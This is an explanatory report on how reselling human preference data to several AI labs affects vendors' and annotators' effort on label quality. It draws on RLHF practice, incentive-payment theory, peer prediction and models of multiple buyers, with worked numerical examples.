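# Selling the same human feedback data to several AI labs: effects on the effort vendors put into quality

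## How labs buy human feedback, and what changes when it is sold twice

AI labs, the companies that build large language models, train those models partly on human opinion. People read pairs of answers from a model and say which is better, and the lab uses many thousands of these choices to change how the model writes. Some labs hire these people, called annotators, themselves, but much of the work goes through vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit and manage annotators and sell the results. Scale AI's revenue was running at about $750 million a year in late 2023, according to a Forbes report quoted in the Interconnects newsletter article *Alignment-as-a-service*.

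A vendor delivers its judgements as a file, which costs almost nothing to copy, so it can sell the same judgements to several labs. This could lead the vendor to take less care over them, because the labs cannot see how carefully the annotators worked, and each may hope that the others will pay for quality or check it. But the vendor could also take more care, since several customers together can pay for work that no single customer would fund. No study seems to test this directly on preference data, so any answer must rely on economic theory, experiments with similar problems and what the industry has disclosed.

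### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of an online course on training language models, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A person's recorded answer is a preference label, a judgement of which of two or more AI outputs is better. Labs want these labels because nobody has a formula for a good poem or a kind tone. People also find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The label only ranks the answers, so both can be bad or wrong.

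Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write a label as four items (x, y₁, y₂, Z). Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is 1 if the annotator prefers the first answer and 0 if the second. From a large pile of these the lab fits a reward model, a separate neural network that gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

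P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some labs skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but they depend just as much on the labels.

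Human feedback can improve a model a lot. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a project of the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on human labels and used it to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. Its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

### Who sees what

NVIDIA published unusually full details of how the same project worked, from lab to vendor to annotator. NVIDIA selected the prompts, generated the answers with 17 different models and wrote the guidelines. Scale AI recruited and managed the annotators for general, scientific and programming questions, and a second vendor, Translated, did so for 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them independently judged each pair of answers, rating one from "slightly better"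 to "much better" than the other, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. NVIDIA then kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the pair if those three still differed too much, which left about 40,000 pairs.

Each party in such a chain knows something the others do not. An annotator knows how closely they read the two answers, but often has no idea which lab placed the order. The vendor knows whom it hired, how it trained them and how strictly it checked their work. It may know little about what happens next: Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in a neighbouring trade for the research group Epoch AI, found that vendors often could not tell how labs used what they had bought. (That trade sells practice tasks for AI models, which come with automatic grading, so its habits carry over to preference labels only in part.)

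The lab sees the labels and, some time later, a trained model, but it may not know why the labels came out as they did. NVIDIA wrote the guidelines and paid for the work, yet could not tell why the labels from Scale AI clustered around firm verdicts while those from Translated clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts might have been easier, so that the answers differed less.

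A lab that orders its own labels has some chances to fix problems during collection. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, under which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. The lab and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. They spend the early weeks on calibration, and the lab expects to discard a good part of those batches. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the labels improve its model. A lab that buys a copy of the finished dataset has no part in this process, so it gets whatever the first customer demanded or the vendor chose to do unprompted.

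### Effort that the buyer cannot see

Effort here means the costly care that makes labels more accurate. An annotator spends it by reading both answers properly and looking up a doubtful fact. A vendor spends it on recruiting, training and checking. Liu and colleagues model the annotator's part very simply. An annotator who takes care over a pair gives a label that follows real human preference, so that if a fraction p of people would choose the first answer, the label favours it with probability p. An annotator who does not take care flips a coin. Someone who takes care with probability η therefore picks the first answer with probability

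ηp + (1 − η)/2

If 90% of people would prefer the first of two answers, a careful annotator will choose it 90% of the time. An annotator who takes care on only half the pairs and flips a coin for the rest will choose it 70% of the time, and one who always flips a coin will choose it 50% of the time. Even a coin flip often picks the popular answer, so a single label can't show that an annotator was careless.

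This creates a risk of moral hazard, the temptation to save on effort when the party paying for it cannot observe it. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the problem is worse for preference labels than for older kinds of labelling, such as saying whether a photograph contains a cat. First, there is usually no true answer to check against, because people legitimately differ. Second, the finished model's performance is a delayed and noisy signal that mixes the work of many annotators. They model a company dealing directly with an annotator. With a vendor in between, the problem occurs twice, because the vendor has to get careful work out of its annotators and also saves money by checking them less.

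How often vendors give in to the temptation is a separate question. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, the industry commentator seanzcai complains that sellers can pitch poor data as good data with little outside scrutiny. The complaint fits what the theory would predict, but seanzcai offers evaluations to data companies and so has something to gain from making it.

### Three practices that pass for resale

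"Selling the same data twice" can describe quite different things, and they have different effects on effort.

In the simplest case, a vendor delivers copies of one finished dataset, including its prompts, answers and labels, to several labs. A dataset is a non-rival good, meaning that one party's use doesn't leave less for others. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) adds that it is only partly excludable, because a seller can restrict access but anyone who has access can easily make copies. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* and Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen* are public catalogues of finished datasets for coding, office work and science. Neither lists preference comparisons, and Surge AI's *Products* page lists RLHF data and off-the-shelf data separately. A catalogue entry does not prove that more than one lab has bought the dataset.

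Preference labels might be missing from these catalogues for a technical reason. They work best when the answers being compared come from the lab's own model or a close relative of it, which practitioners call "on-policy" data, because another lab's model makes different mistakes. Interconnects considered a business that would buy $20 million of data and reuse it for one customer after another, and named the need for on-policy data as the main obstacle. But labels on other models' answers can still help. None of the 17 models that wrote the answers for NVIDIA's dataset was a Llama model, yet the labels helped to improve Llama a great deal. Labels on Llama's own answers might have helped more, but the experiment didn't test this. NVIDIA also released the dataset under a licence that lets any lab copy it and use it commercially. So preference labels can serve several labs, though they are probably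 somewhat less effective when shared.

A vendor can also reuse parts of an order, such as a set of good prompts or a rubric (a written scoring guide), with answers from the next customer's model. Toloka offers to extend its datasets or adapt them to a buyer's field. For preference data, this saves only the work of writing prompts, because people still have to judge which of the new answers is better. Even so, customers may object to the reuse. The Interconnects article describes an imagined purchase in which its author, as the buyer, insists early on that the vendor not sell any of the prompts to anyone else.

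A vendor also reuses its annotators, training courses and checking software from one order to the next. Barber and Denain report that buyers are partly paying for this organisation and for the vendor's ability to staff a project fast. Better checking software helps every customer, so its cost spreads over all of them, much as the cost of a shared dataset does. But an hour of an annotator's time can go to only one customer. The vendor can give its best people to one lab and its weakest to another, and Lambert notes that vendors do put large accounts first. A vendor selling copies of one dataset can't favour a customer this way, because every buyer gets the same labels.

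Strictly speaking, only copying a finished dataset counts as resale. Below, a shared sale means selling the same data to more than one lab, and an exclusive sale means selling it to only one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most licences for existing content are non-exclusive, but their evidence comes largely from news archives, images and music, and labels made to order may well be different.

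### When better labels are worth their cost

Suppose a vendor is deciding whether to add another round of checking. If one lab will receive the labels, the round is worth doing when its value to that lab exceeds its cost. If five labs will receive identical copies, the same round improves all five, and the vendor pays for it once. The right comparison is then between the cost and the five values added together. Efficient effort is the level at which one more unit costs as much as it is worth to all buyers together:

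MV₁ + MV₂ + … + MVₙ = MC

MV₁, the marginal value, is what one more unit of the vendor's effort is worth to the first lab, and MC, the marginal cost, is what that unit costs the vendor. Effort is at the efficient level when the marginal values to all the labs buying the data add up to MC. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, and it also applies to street lighting.

Selling the same data to several labs can pay for quality that no single lab would fund. In an invented example, a vendor can spend an extra $3 million to produce careful labels instead of routine ones, with no option in between, and the improvement is worth $1 million to each of five labs. A lab that paid for it alone would lose $2 million, but the five labs together gain $5 million, which is more than the work costs. If each lab pays $0.7 million extra, the vendor collects $3.5 million and keeps $0.5 million after the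 added cost, and each lab comes out $0.3 million ahead.

The $1 million must be the improvement's value to a lab whose rivals also have it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that data loses value as more labs get access. If sharing cut the value to $0.5 million per lab, the five labs together would gain only $2.5 million, too little to justify making the careful labels for a shared sale. A lab that valued sole possession at more than $3 million could still commission them exclusively.

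The example also assumes that the labs can tell whether they received careful labels. If they can't, the vendor can deliver routine labels once it has been paid and keep the whole $3.5 million. Labs that expect this will pay only for routine labels, so the vendor won't make careful ones. Letting buyers examine the data first creates another problem, because a buyer who has seen a full dataset can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. Surge AI works around it by letting selected labs train on the full dataset and pay only if their results improve, which requires the vendor to trust the labs. Some payment schemes reward quality even when buyers can't observe effort, but they also have limits.

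Suppose a lab can check the data's quality by inspecting it, with anything from spot checks to a trial training run, and a thorough inspection costs $0.4 million. No lab will do this alone, because each stands to gain only $0.3 million. Five labs could split the cost at $80,000 each, and one inspection would be enough because their copies are identical. But each lab would rather one of the others did it. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from quality or inspection that another buyer paid for. Even a lab that pays the list price for its copy, rather than pirating it, can free-ride by leaving the checking, the complaints and any bonus for good work to its competitors.

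When another lab buys the same data, the vendor can afford to put more effort into quality, because it receives another payment but pays for that effort only once. But the other labs also have one more reason to leave the checking to someone else, and a vendor that expects nobody to check has little reason to spend the money on quality.

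## Theory: how one buyer can pay for effort it cannot see

A lab that is the only buyer of the labels can't rely on others to pay for them or check them. It still faces moral hazard, but economic theory offers a fairly good solution. The lab can compare each source's answer with those of all the other sources, and pay less when they are far apart. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, proved that under certain conditions a buyer who pays this way gets exactly the effort it wants and pays no more than that effort costs. However, a feedback vendor can break the most important of those conditions.

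### Paying by distance from everyone else's answer

Take a question with a true numerical answer t, which the buyer doesn't know. A source that spends effort e on the question reports

y = t + noise

The noise averages zero and has variance σ²(e). Variance is the average squared error, so a lower variance means a more accurate report. Effort lowers the variance, but each additional unit lowers it by less. Cai and colleagues measure effort in money, so one unit costs the source one dollar.

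The buyer never learns t and so cannot pay for accuracy directly. Instead it predicts the source's answer from everyone else's reports. If all the sources answered the same question, the prediction ŷ can simply be the average of the others. If they answered different but related questions, the buyer can get ŷ from a method such as linear regression. It then pays the source

c − a(y − ŷ)²

Here c is a fixed fee and a is the fine for each unit of squared disagreement. This is a leave-one-out payment because each source's pay depends on a prediction made without that source's data.

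The prediction contains errors too, and V stands for their variance. The gap y − ŷ equals the source's error minus the prediction's error. Squaring it gives the two squared errors minus twice their product. If the errors are independent, the product averages zero, which leaves

expected payment = c − a(σ²(e) + V)

The source keeps this amount minus its effort e. One more dollar of effort cuts the expected fine by a times the fall in variance, so the source keeps adding effort until that saving is down to a dollar:

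a × (fall in variance from one more unit of effort) = 1

Neither c nor V appears in this condition, because the source gets c regardless of its effort and V depends only on the work of others. The buyer therefore controls the source's effort through a alone, and the source's best choice is the same whether the others are diligent or lazy, which makes it a dominant strategy. The buyer can set c equal to e + a(σ²(e) + V), which makes the expected payment e, so the source breaks even.

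With linear regression and similar methods, the buyer's total error is a weighted sum of the sources' variances, so the best a equals the value to the buyer of reducing this source's variance by one unit. A source that faces this fine weighs accuracy against effort as the buyer would, so its effort is efficient for a sale to one buyer. Cai and colleagues show that the buyer does as well as if it could order each source to do a set amount of work and reimburse it exactly.

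### An example with five annotators

Suppose five annotators each estimate the quality of the same answer in points, and the variance of an estimate is

σ²(e) = K·exp(−e)

K is the variance of an estimate made with no effort at all. Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings*, use a curve of this kind. One more unit of effort lowers the variance at the rate K·exp(−e), so the condition becomes aK·exp(−e) = 1. Solving it gives

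e = ln(aK) and σ²(e) = 1/a

as long as aK is greater than 1. (If it is smaller, the fine is too low to be worth any effort.)

Let K be 4, so that a careless estimate is typically off by two points, and let the lab set a at $4. Each annotator then spends ln(16), or $2.77, of effort. The variance falls to 0.25, a typical error of half a point. The average of the other four estimates has a variance of 0.0625, so the expected fine is 4 × 0.3125, or $1.25. A fee of $4.02 covers the fine and the effort. An annotator can expect the following profit after the cost of effort:

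| | The other four are careful | The other four make no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator is careful | $0.00 | −$3.75 |
| Annotator makes no effort | −$12.23 | −$15.98 |

Lazy colleagues make everyone worse off because they make the prediction less accurate, but being careful is worth $12.23 to the annotator whether or not colleagues are lazy. A single buyer can therefore get careful labels even though it cannot see effort. If an exclusive sale produces careless labels, either the lab hasn't offered such a payment or the payment's conditions don't hold.

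### What the lab would have to know

Cai and colleagues assume that everyone knows how effort turns into accuracy. No lab has such a curve for its annotators, but a lab that gets the curve wrong can still get the accuracy it wants. Suppose the lab in the example is wrong about K, which is really 8. Annotators respond to the same $4 fine by spending $3.47 instead of $2.77, and the variance is still 0.25. But they now lose 69 cents on each estimate and will refuse the work until the lab raises the fee. If K is really 2, they spend 69 cents less than the lab thinks and keep the difference. So with this curve, a lab that is wrong about K loses money or annotators, but those who accept the work deliver the same accuracy. The lab still has to know what accuracy is worth to it, which is hard to judge from the finished model.

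The fines are a more practical obstacle. An annotator who makes no effort in the example would owe the lab $12.23 on average, and few people would sign a contract that could leave them in debt for a day's work. The lab can raise c until nobody owes anything without changing effort, but then it pays far more than the effort costs. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2019) also explicitly assumes that sources care only about their average pay. Real annotators would probably want extra money to accept pay that varies with other people's mistakes.

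### When people honestly disagree

The theorem is about estimates of a true value, but preference labels often have no true value. Differences in taste don't by themselves weaken the incentive to take care. If they add a variance of 1 to every estimate in the example, the expected fine rises by $5, the lab raises the fee by $5, and everyone chooses the same effort as before.

The harm comes from another assumption that Westenbroek and colleagues state, that a source chooses how accurate its report is but not what it says. An annotator can enter anything, so one who knows that their taste is unusual can reduce the fine by reporting what they expect other people to like. The lab then loses the disagreement it may have wanted to measure.

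Preference labels are also choices rather than numbers, so the squared gap is a poor fit. Some pairs show nothing about effort, because if half of people prefer each answer, no one can tell a careful annotator's choice from a coin flip by comparing it with other people's choices.

### Paying for agreement

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a method for opinions called peer prediction. The buyer pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. If the buyer sets the payments correctly, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by reporting dishonestly when everyone else is honest. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that setting the payments correctly requires the buyer to know beforehand how people's opinions are correlated.

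Honesty is seldom the only equilibrium. The simplest version pays two annotators whenever they agree. If both always pick the answer on the left, they agree every time without reading anything. Researchers call this an uninformative equilibrium, and it is hard to eliminate. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that with two people, one task and two possible answers, any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty does. Experiments have given conflicting results on how often people settle on such equilibria.

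Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, avoid this problem for yes-or-no judgements by giving people several tasks. Their rule pays two people for agreeing on a shared task, minus the agreement expected from how often each person gives each answer on other tasks. Two annotators who always pick the left answer agree 100% of the time, but the expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Two who flip coins agree half the time, as expected, and also earn nothing on average.

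Suppose both annotators read carefully, and in each pair of answers 90% of people would prefer the same one, which appears on the left half the time. The annotators agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with the 50% expected by chance, so each earns the difference, 0.32 per pair, in whatever unit the lab chooses. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. Their proof assumes that each task has a correct answer, even though nobody can look it up.

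This guarantee is weaker than the one for the leave-one-out payment, because each annotator has to trust that the others are working. If the other annotator flips a coin for each answer, the two agree 50% of the time however carefully the first one reads, so the first earns nothing extra for taking care. If the other takes care on half the pairs, the first earns half as much extra as if the other took care on all of them.

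Later designs deal with labels that are closer to what labs buy. Many labs ask for grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", and neighbouring grades tend to be correlated across annotators. If the buyer rewards only exact matches, two annotators can gain by merging neighbouring grades into one. Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement rule removes this gain by treating two reports as a match whenever one makes the other more likely. Under this rule, no strategy pays more than honesty, and every strategy that avoids the effort pays strictly less. In 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given each other, the researchers found that the older rule's condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

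These rules also treat all tasks as interchangeable, but comparisons are related. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this pattern. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B. That suggests that A is good and B is bad, so a third answer, C, will probably beat B and lose to A. The buyer pays the annotator a bonus if a second annotator prefers C to B, and deducts a penalty if a third prefers C to A. Honest reporting then pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike, except that it can pay the same as everyone reporting the opposite of what they think. The rule suits labs that already generate several answers to each prompt.

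Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to plain agreement but apply it to rankings. Annotators rank several answers, and the buyer pays for each pair of answers that two annotators put in the same order. Paying for plain agreement usually encourages people to hide minority views. For example, a reviewer who expects everyone else to approve nearly every paper does best to approve a weak one too. Comparisons can avoid this if nobody has reason beforehand to expect one answer to win, because an annotator's own preference is then the best guess at someone else's. Honest reporting also raises the chance of reaching any given level of pay, so it suits people who dislike risk, which answers one objection to the leave-one-out payment.

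But an annotator often has reason to expect one answer to win. If everybody knows that most people choose the longer answer, someone who prefers short ones is better off hiding that preference. The proof that honesty beats every other joint strategy also requires that annotators can't coordinate by ranking the answers on an outside label, such as file number.

### When one vendor controls the checkers

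All these schemes treat agreement as a sign of effort, but annotators can now agree without reading anything, by pasting each pair into the same chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models to cheat at summarising text.

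Their remedy is for the buyer to ask a chatbot too. The buyer keeps only the pairs on which its own chatbot gave the same verdict, and tests whether two annotators agree more often on the same pair than on two different ones. Annotators who read the answers will agree more often on the same pair, but those who copied that chatbot will show little difference, because they gave nearly the same verdict on all these pairs.

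Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 10,461 real preference comparisons, replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheaters who either copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common verdict. Under this method, a randomly chosen real annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% under Correlated Agreement and 65% under plain agreement. The method is weaker if the cheaters use a different model from the buyer's. It can also fail against people who form an honest opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's, though few would bother. The study is the most direct evidence on preference labels, but its cheaters were simulated, and each acted alone among mostly real annotators.

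A vendor decides who labels which pair, sees the labels before the lab does, and collects the money, so it can't be treated as a single annotator acting alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out collusion by assuming that annotators don't know who else is rating the same task, but a lab cannot hide this from the company that assigns the tasks. Shnayder and colleagues state that the scheme of Cai and colleagues is vulnerable to collusion.

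Suppose one vendor employs all five annotators in the example and collects their payments. If it keeps their errors independent, it will want slightly more effort than the lab asked for, because one annotator's care also improves the predictions for the other four. It would spend $3.00 of effort on each estimate and make a total profit of 13 cents. But if it submits the same chatbot estimate five times, every gap is zero, there are no fines, and it collects five fees of about $4.02, or $20.11 in total, for no effort. The errors are no longer independent, so the product that averaged zero in the derivation now cancels the whole fine.

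Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule fails in the same way. Five copies of one set of labels agree on every pair, compared with the 50% agreement expected by chance, so each copy earns 0.50 per pair, more than the 0.32 that honest work earned.

The vendor could also fake agreement without a chatbot. It could have one person label each pair carefully and submit the result under five names, or change the labels that disagree before delivery. Comparing the labels with a chatbot's verdicts would not expose this, because a person formed the opinion. Labs that screen labels by agreement, as NVIDIA did, could also be fooled. None of this shows that vendors do it. A vendor also has a reputation and future contracts to lose, which these models leave out.

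The theorem therefore treats a vendor with five annotators as one source. In the single-source case that Cai and colleagues consider, the source's pay can depend only on its own report, so it makes the least effort it can, whatever the buyer offers. The lab needs a comparison that the vendor doesn't control. Cai and colleagues note that if the buyer can observe a true answer, that answer serves as a report with no error, which is roughly what a golden question provides. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small chance that a trustworthy rater is working on each task makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium, although this too assumes that the other raters don't collude.

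A lab could also send some of the same pairs to a rival vendor. If one pair in ten goes to both vendors and neither can tell which, a fine ten times as large on those pairs gives the same average incentive as sending every pair to both, though pay varies more. The vendors would have to be independent, which rules out companies that hire the same freelancers or whose annotators consult the same chatbot.

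All of these payments depend on a promise the buyer makes before the annotators start. A lab can make that promise when it commissions its own labels. If it buys a copy of a finished dataset instead, it can still refuse to pay for bad labels, but neither that nor a fine can change how carefully the annotators worked.

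## Theory: what happens when several labs pay for the same labels

A single lab can get careful labels by promising its annotators, before they start, to pay them less the further their answers fall from everyone else's. In the model closest to the case where several labs make such promises to the same annotators and all receive the same labels, the annotators take more care than it is worth to the labs. The labs free-ride only by trying to leave the payment to one another. Older models of shared goods predict too little effort. The results differ because of what the buyers promise before the work starts, and ordinary sales of finished datasets look more like the older models.

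### How several contracts add up

Westenbroek and colleagues developed the model in two papers from 2017 and 2019. It has three stages. First, each lab commits to a payment contract with each source. Each source then decides how much effort to put in, produces one report and gives it to every lab. Finally, the labs compute their estimates and pay.

Every contract has the leave-one-out form c − a(y − ŷ)², but each lab chooses its own c and a. A source that faces M labs adds their contracts together. One more dollar of effort lowers its expected fine at all the labs at once, so it keeps adding effort until

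(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M) × (fall in variance from one more unit of effort) = 1

The source's effort depends only on the sum of the a's. A lab with a small a gets the same quality as a lab with a large one, and the 2017 paper proves that the source gains nothing by adding noise to the copy it gives the lab with the small a. The fixed fees together only have to be large enough that the source doesn't lose money by taking part.

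Each lab chooses its contracts to minimise

own estimation error − ζ × (rivals' estimation errors) + payments to sources

The number ζ (zeta) measures the rivalry between two labs and can differ from pair to pair. At 0, the quality of the other lab's estimate doesn't affect a lab, while at 1, a lab loses as much from an improvement in its rival's estimate as it gains from an equal improvement in its own.

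Better data from a shared source improves every lab's estimates. Westenbroek and colleagues therefore define a lab's net benefit, γ (gamma), as the value to that lab of lowering a source's variance by one unit, minus the harm from its rivals getting the same improvement. Effort is efficient for the labs and sources together when the a's add up to the sum of the labs' γ's. This is the Samuelson condition again, with γ as each lab's marginal value.

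### Why effort ends up too high

Two labs now buy estimates from the five annotators in the single-buyer example, whose variance is 4·exp(−e). The labs aren't rivals, and each has a γ of $4, so the efficient sum of the a's is $8. If the labs start at that sum, each with an a of $4, every annotator spends ln(32), or $3.47, of effort on an estimate, and the variance is 0.125.

Lab A now considers raising its a for one annotator, just enough to lower that annotator's variance by another 0.01. This takes the annotator about 8 cents of extra effort, and somebody has to pay for it. Lab A gains in three ways:

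- Its own estimate improves, which is worth 4 cents to it.
- Lab B's expected fine on this annotator falls by 4 cents, so lab B pays the annotator 4 cents more.
- Lab B compares the other four annotators with a prediction that has now become more accurate, so it fines them less too. This comes to a quarter of a cent each, or 1 cent in total.

Lab A can cut its own fixed fees by the 5 cents that lab B has added without losing any annotators. It pays 3 cents more and gets accuracy worth 4 cents, so it raises its a. Lab B also gets accuracy worth 4 cents but pays 5 cents more. Together the labs spend 8 cents to gain 8 cents, and any further increase costs them more than it brings in. But each lab still profits from raising its own a, because the other lab bears some of the cost.

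Because of the second gain, the labs don't induce too little effort. When lab A gets an annotator to work harder, lab B automatically pays part of the cost through its own contract, in an amount exactly equal to its benefit. Without the third gain, each lab would set a equal to its own γ and effort would be efficient, but the third gain pushes effort too high. Westenbroek and colleagues call payments with this third effect "coupled" because one source's accuracy changes what another source earns.

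Each lab's best choice of a for one source is

a = γ + (what one unit less variance at that source adds to rivals' payments to other sources)

Neither paper works out the simplest case, but it follows from this equation. Let M identical labs buy from N identical sources that all estimate the same quantity, as the annotators do. A lab predicts each source's answer from the average of the other N − 1, so one source's variance enters that prediction with a weight of 1/(N − 1)². There are M − 1 rival labs, each with contracts with N − 1 other sources. The equation becomes

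a = γ + a(M − 1)/(N − 1)

which gives

a = γ(N − 1)/(N − M)

This is above γ when there are at least two labs and M is smaller than N. With two labs and 11 sources, a is 11% above the efficient level, and the variance is 10% below its efficient level if effort lowers variance along the same exponential curve. The table shows how far a exceeds the efficient level for other numbers of labs and sources.

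| | 2 labs | 3 labs | 5 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sources | 33% | 100% | no equilibrium |
| 11 sources | 11% | 25% | 67% |
| 101 sources | 1% | 2% | 4% |

In the example with five annotators and two labs, each lab ends up with an a of $5.33. Annotators spend $3.75 on each estimate, which is 29 cents more than is efficient. The labs gain only 25 cents' worth of accuracy from that extra spending, so 4 cents is wasted. Under an exclusive sale to one of these labs, the annotators would have spent only $2.77, so the shared sale produces much better data.

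In the 2019 paper's equations and the 2017 paper's proof, equilibrium effort is above the efficient level whenever payments are coupled and effort has no upper limit. The 2019 paper describes free-riding between buyers and inefficient outcomes, which can easily be mistaken for a prediction of poor quality. The 2017 paper says that each buyer ignores how its better estimates hurt the others. The relevant harm is a higher bill rather than lost customers, because effort is still too high when ζ is zero.

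### When the fines never settle

If there are at least as many labs as sources, the formula has no sensible solution. With three labs and three sources, each lab's best a is always γ more than its rivals currently offer. Every increase leads to another, so under any set of contracts some lab would gain by changing its own, and there is no equilibrium.

Westenbroek and colleagues prove more generally that when sources have no limit on effort, there is either no equilibrium or infinitely many. An equilibrium exists only if the coupling is weak enough for each round of increases to be smaller than the last (formally, the matrix of coupling terms must have a spectral radius below 1). This condition doesn't depend on how valuable the data is, so the payment formula alone can leave labs with no stable set of contracts, even when they would all gain greatly from a deal.

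People can't work infinitely hard, so the 2019 paper also considers sources with a maximum effort. This case always has infinitely many equilibria, and effort may differ between them. With five labs and five annotators, there is one equilibrium in which all the annotators work as hard as they can.

The efficient outcome is an equilibrium only if the payments aren't coupled at all. The paper proves this both with and without a limit on effort, though with a limit the result requires the efficient effort to be below the maximum. Labs that use linear regression usually have coupled payments, because regression normally predicts each source's answer from the others' data.

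The 2017 paper gives a way to calculate the waste. It adds up the labs' losses from inaccurate estimates and the sources' effort, and divides the total in equilibrium by the lowest total possible. For identical sources, let G be the sum of the γ's and A the sum of the equilibrium a's. With the exponential curve from the example, the ratio is

(G/A + ln(KA)) / (1 + ln(KG))

The ratio is 1.008 with two labs and five annotators, a waste of less than 1%. With four labs, A is four times G and the ratio is 1.12.

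The paper's example has two labs, each fitting a straight line through reports from two sources. If the sources measure at opposite ends of the range, the payments aren't coupled and the ratio is 1. As one source's location approaches the other's, the line becomes harder to estimate and the fines rise without limit. The paper's formulas give a limit of 2 for the ratio, because effort grows only with the logarithm of the fines, although Westenbroek and colleagues report that the ratio goes to infinity.

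How much this matters for preference labels depends on what counts as a source. If thousands of annotators work independently, the coupling is tiny and effort is almost efficient. But a vendor that controls its annotators' answers behaves like a single source, and a lab may have only a few vendors to compare. Five labs that buy from the same three vendors would be in the range where no equilibrium exists. The model fits preference labels only roughly, since it is about numerical estimates and assumes that sources can't choose what to report.

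### Who pays

When equilibria exist in the model without a limit on effort, they all have the same a's, and therefore the same effort, and differ only in the fixed fees. In the example, the two labs' fees for an estimate must total $5.00. Each fee must be at least 63 cents to cover the expected fine under that lab's contract, because the annotator would refuse a contract that loses money on average. Any split within these limits is an equilibrium. The labs could pay half each, or one could pay the full $3.75 for the annotator's effort, net of expected fines, while the other paid nothing on average.

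The lab that pays nothing still gives the annotator a reason to be careful, because it has committed to the same $5.33 fine as the other lab and would collect money if the annotator became careless. A lab that buys a copy of a finished dataset makes no such commitment.

Westenbroek and colleagues also let each source sell to only some of the labs. If every source sells to a single lab, there is at most one equilibrium. If even one source sells to two labs, there are infinitely many. The 2019 paper adds that exclusive sales are efficient for a given assignment of sources to labs, which is true if the labs aren't harmed by each other's success. But holding the assignment fixed ignores what the other labs lose by not getting copies of the data, which cost almost nothing to make.

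A different payment formula probably wouldn't determine how much each lab pays. *Failure of Equilibrium Selection Methods* (Wadhwa and Dong, 2020) covers all contracts with a fixed fee plus an amount that depends on effort through something the buyer can observe, such as bonuses for correct answers to golden questions. It assumes that the contracts give each source a single best level of effort, whatever the other sources do. Starting from any equilibrium, one lab can pay a dollar more and another a dollar less, and the contracts will still be in equilibrium as long as every lab's expected payment stays at zero or above.

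Game theorists have rules for picking one equilibrium out of many, and Wadhwa and Dong tried two of the most common. Both rules depend on the constraints that the labs share, in this case that the source's total pay must cover its effort. Paying a dollar costs every lab the same amount, so moving a dollar of the bill from one lab to another changes nothing that the rules depend on. If one division of the bill satisfies the first rule, so does every other division with the same a's. Every equilibrium in which all the labs expect to pay something satisfies the second rule.

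These results concern how the labs divide the bill, not how much effort annotators put in. Golden questions, whose answers are already known, could still help with effort. If a lab fines annotators according to how far their answers are from the known ones, one annotator's accuracy no longer affects another's pay. Effort would then be efficient under the 2019 paper's condition that payments aren't coupled, although the labs could still argue over the bill.

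### Rival labs and the public

The labs in the example don't compete, but real ones do. Rivalry lowers γ, because a lab that pays for better shared data also helps its competitors. Suppose more accurate data is worth $4 per unit of variance to each of the two labs before counting this harm. Then

γ = 4(1 − ζ)

If ζ is 0.75, γ is $1. The efficient sum of the a's falls from $8 to $2, and the labs' equilibrium sum is $2.67. Annotators spend $2.37 on each estimate, which is more than is efficient in the model but less than the $2.77 they would spend under an exclusive sale, where the lab's payments don't help a rival. With five annotators and two labs, a shared sale produces less effort than an exclusive one when ζ is above 0.625.

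When more labs buy the same data, γ turns negative at a lower level of rivalry (ζ). With five identical labs, γ is positive only if ζ is below 0.25. Above that, each lab would be better off if everyone's data got worse, and the theorems no longer apply.

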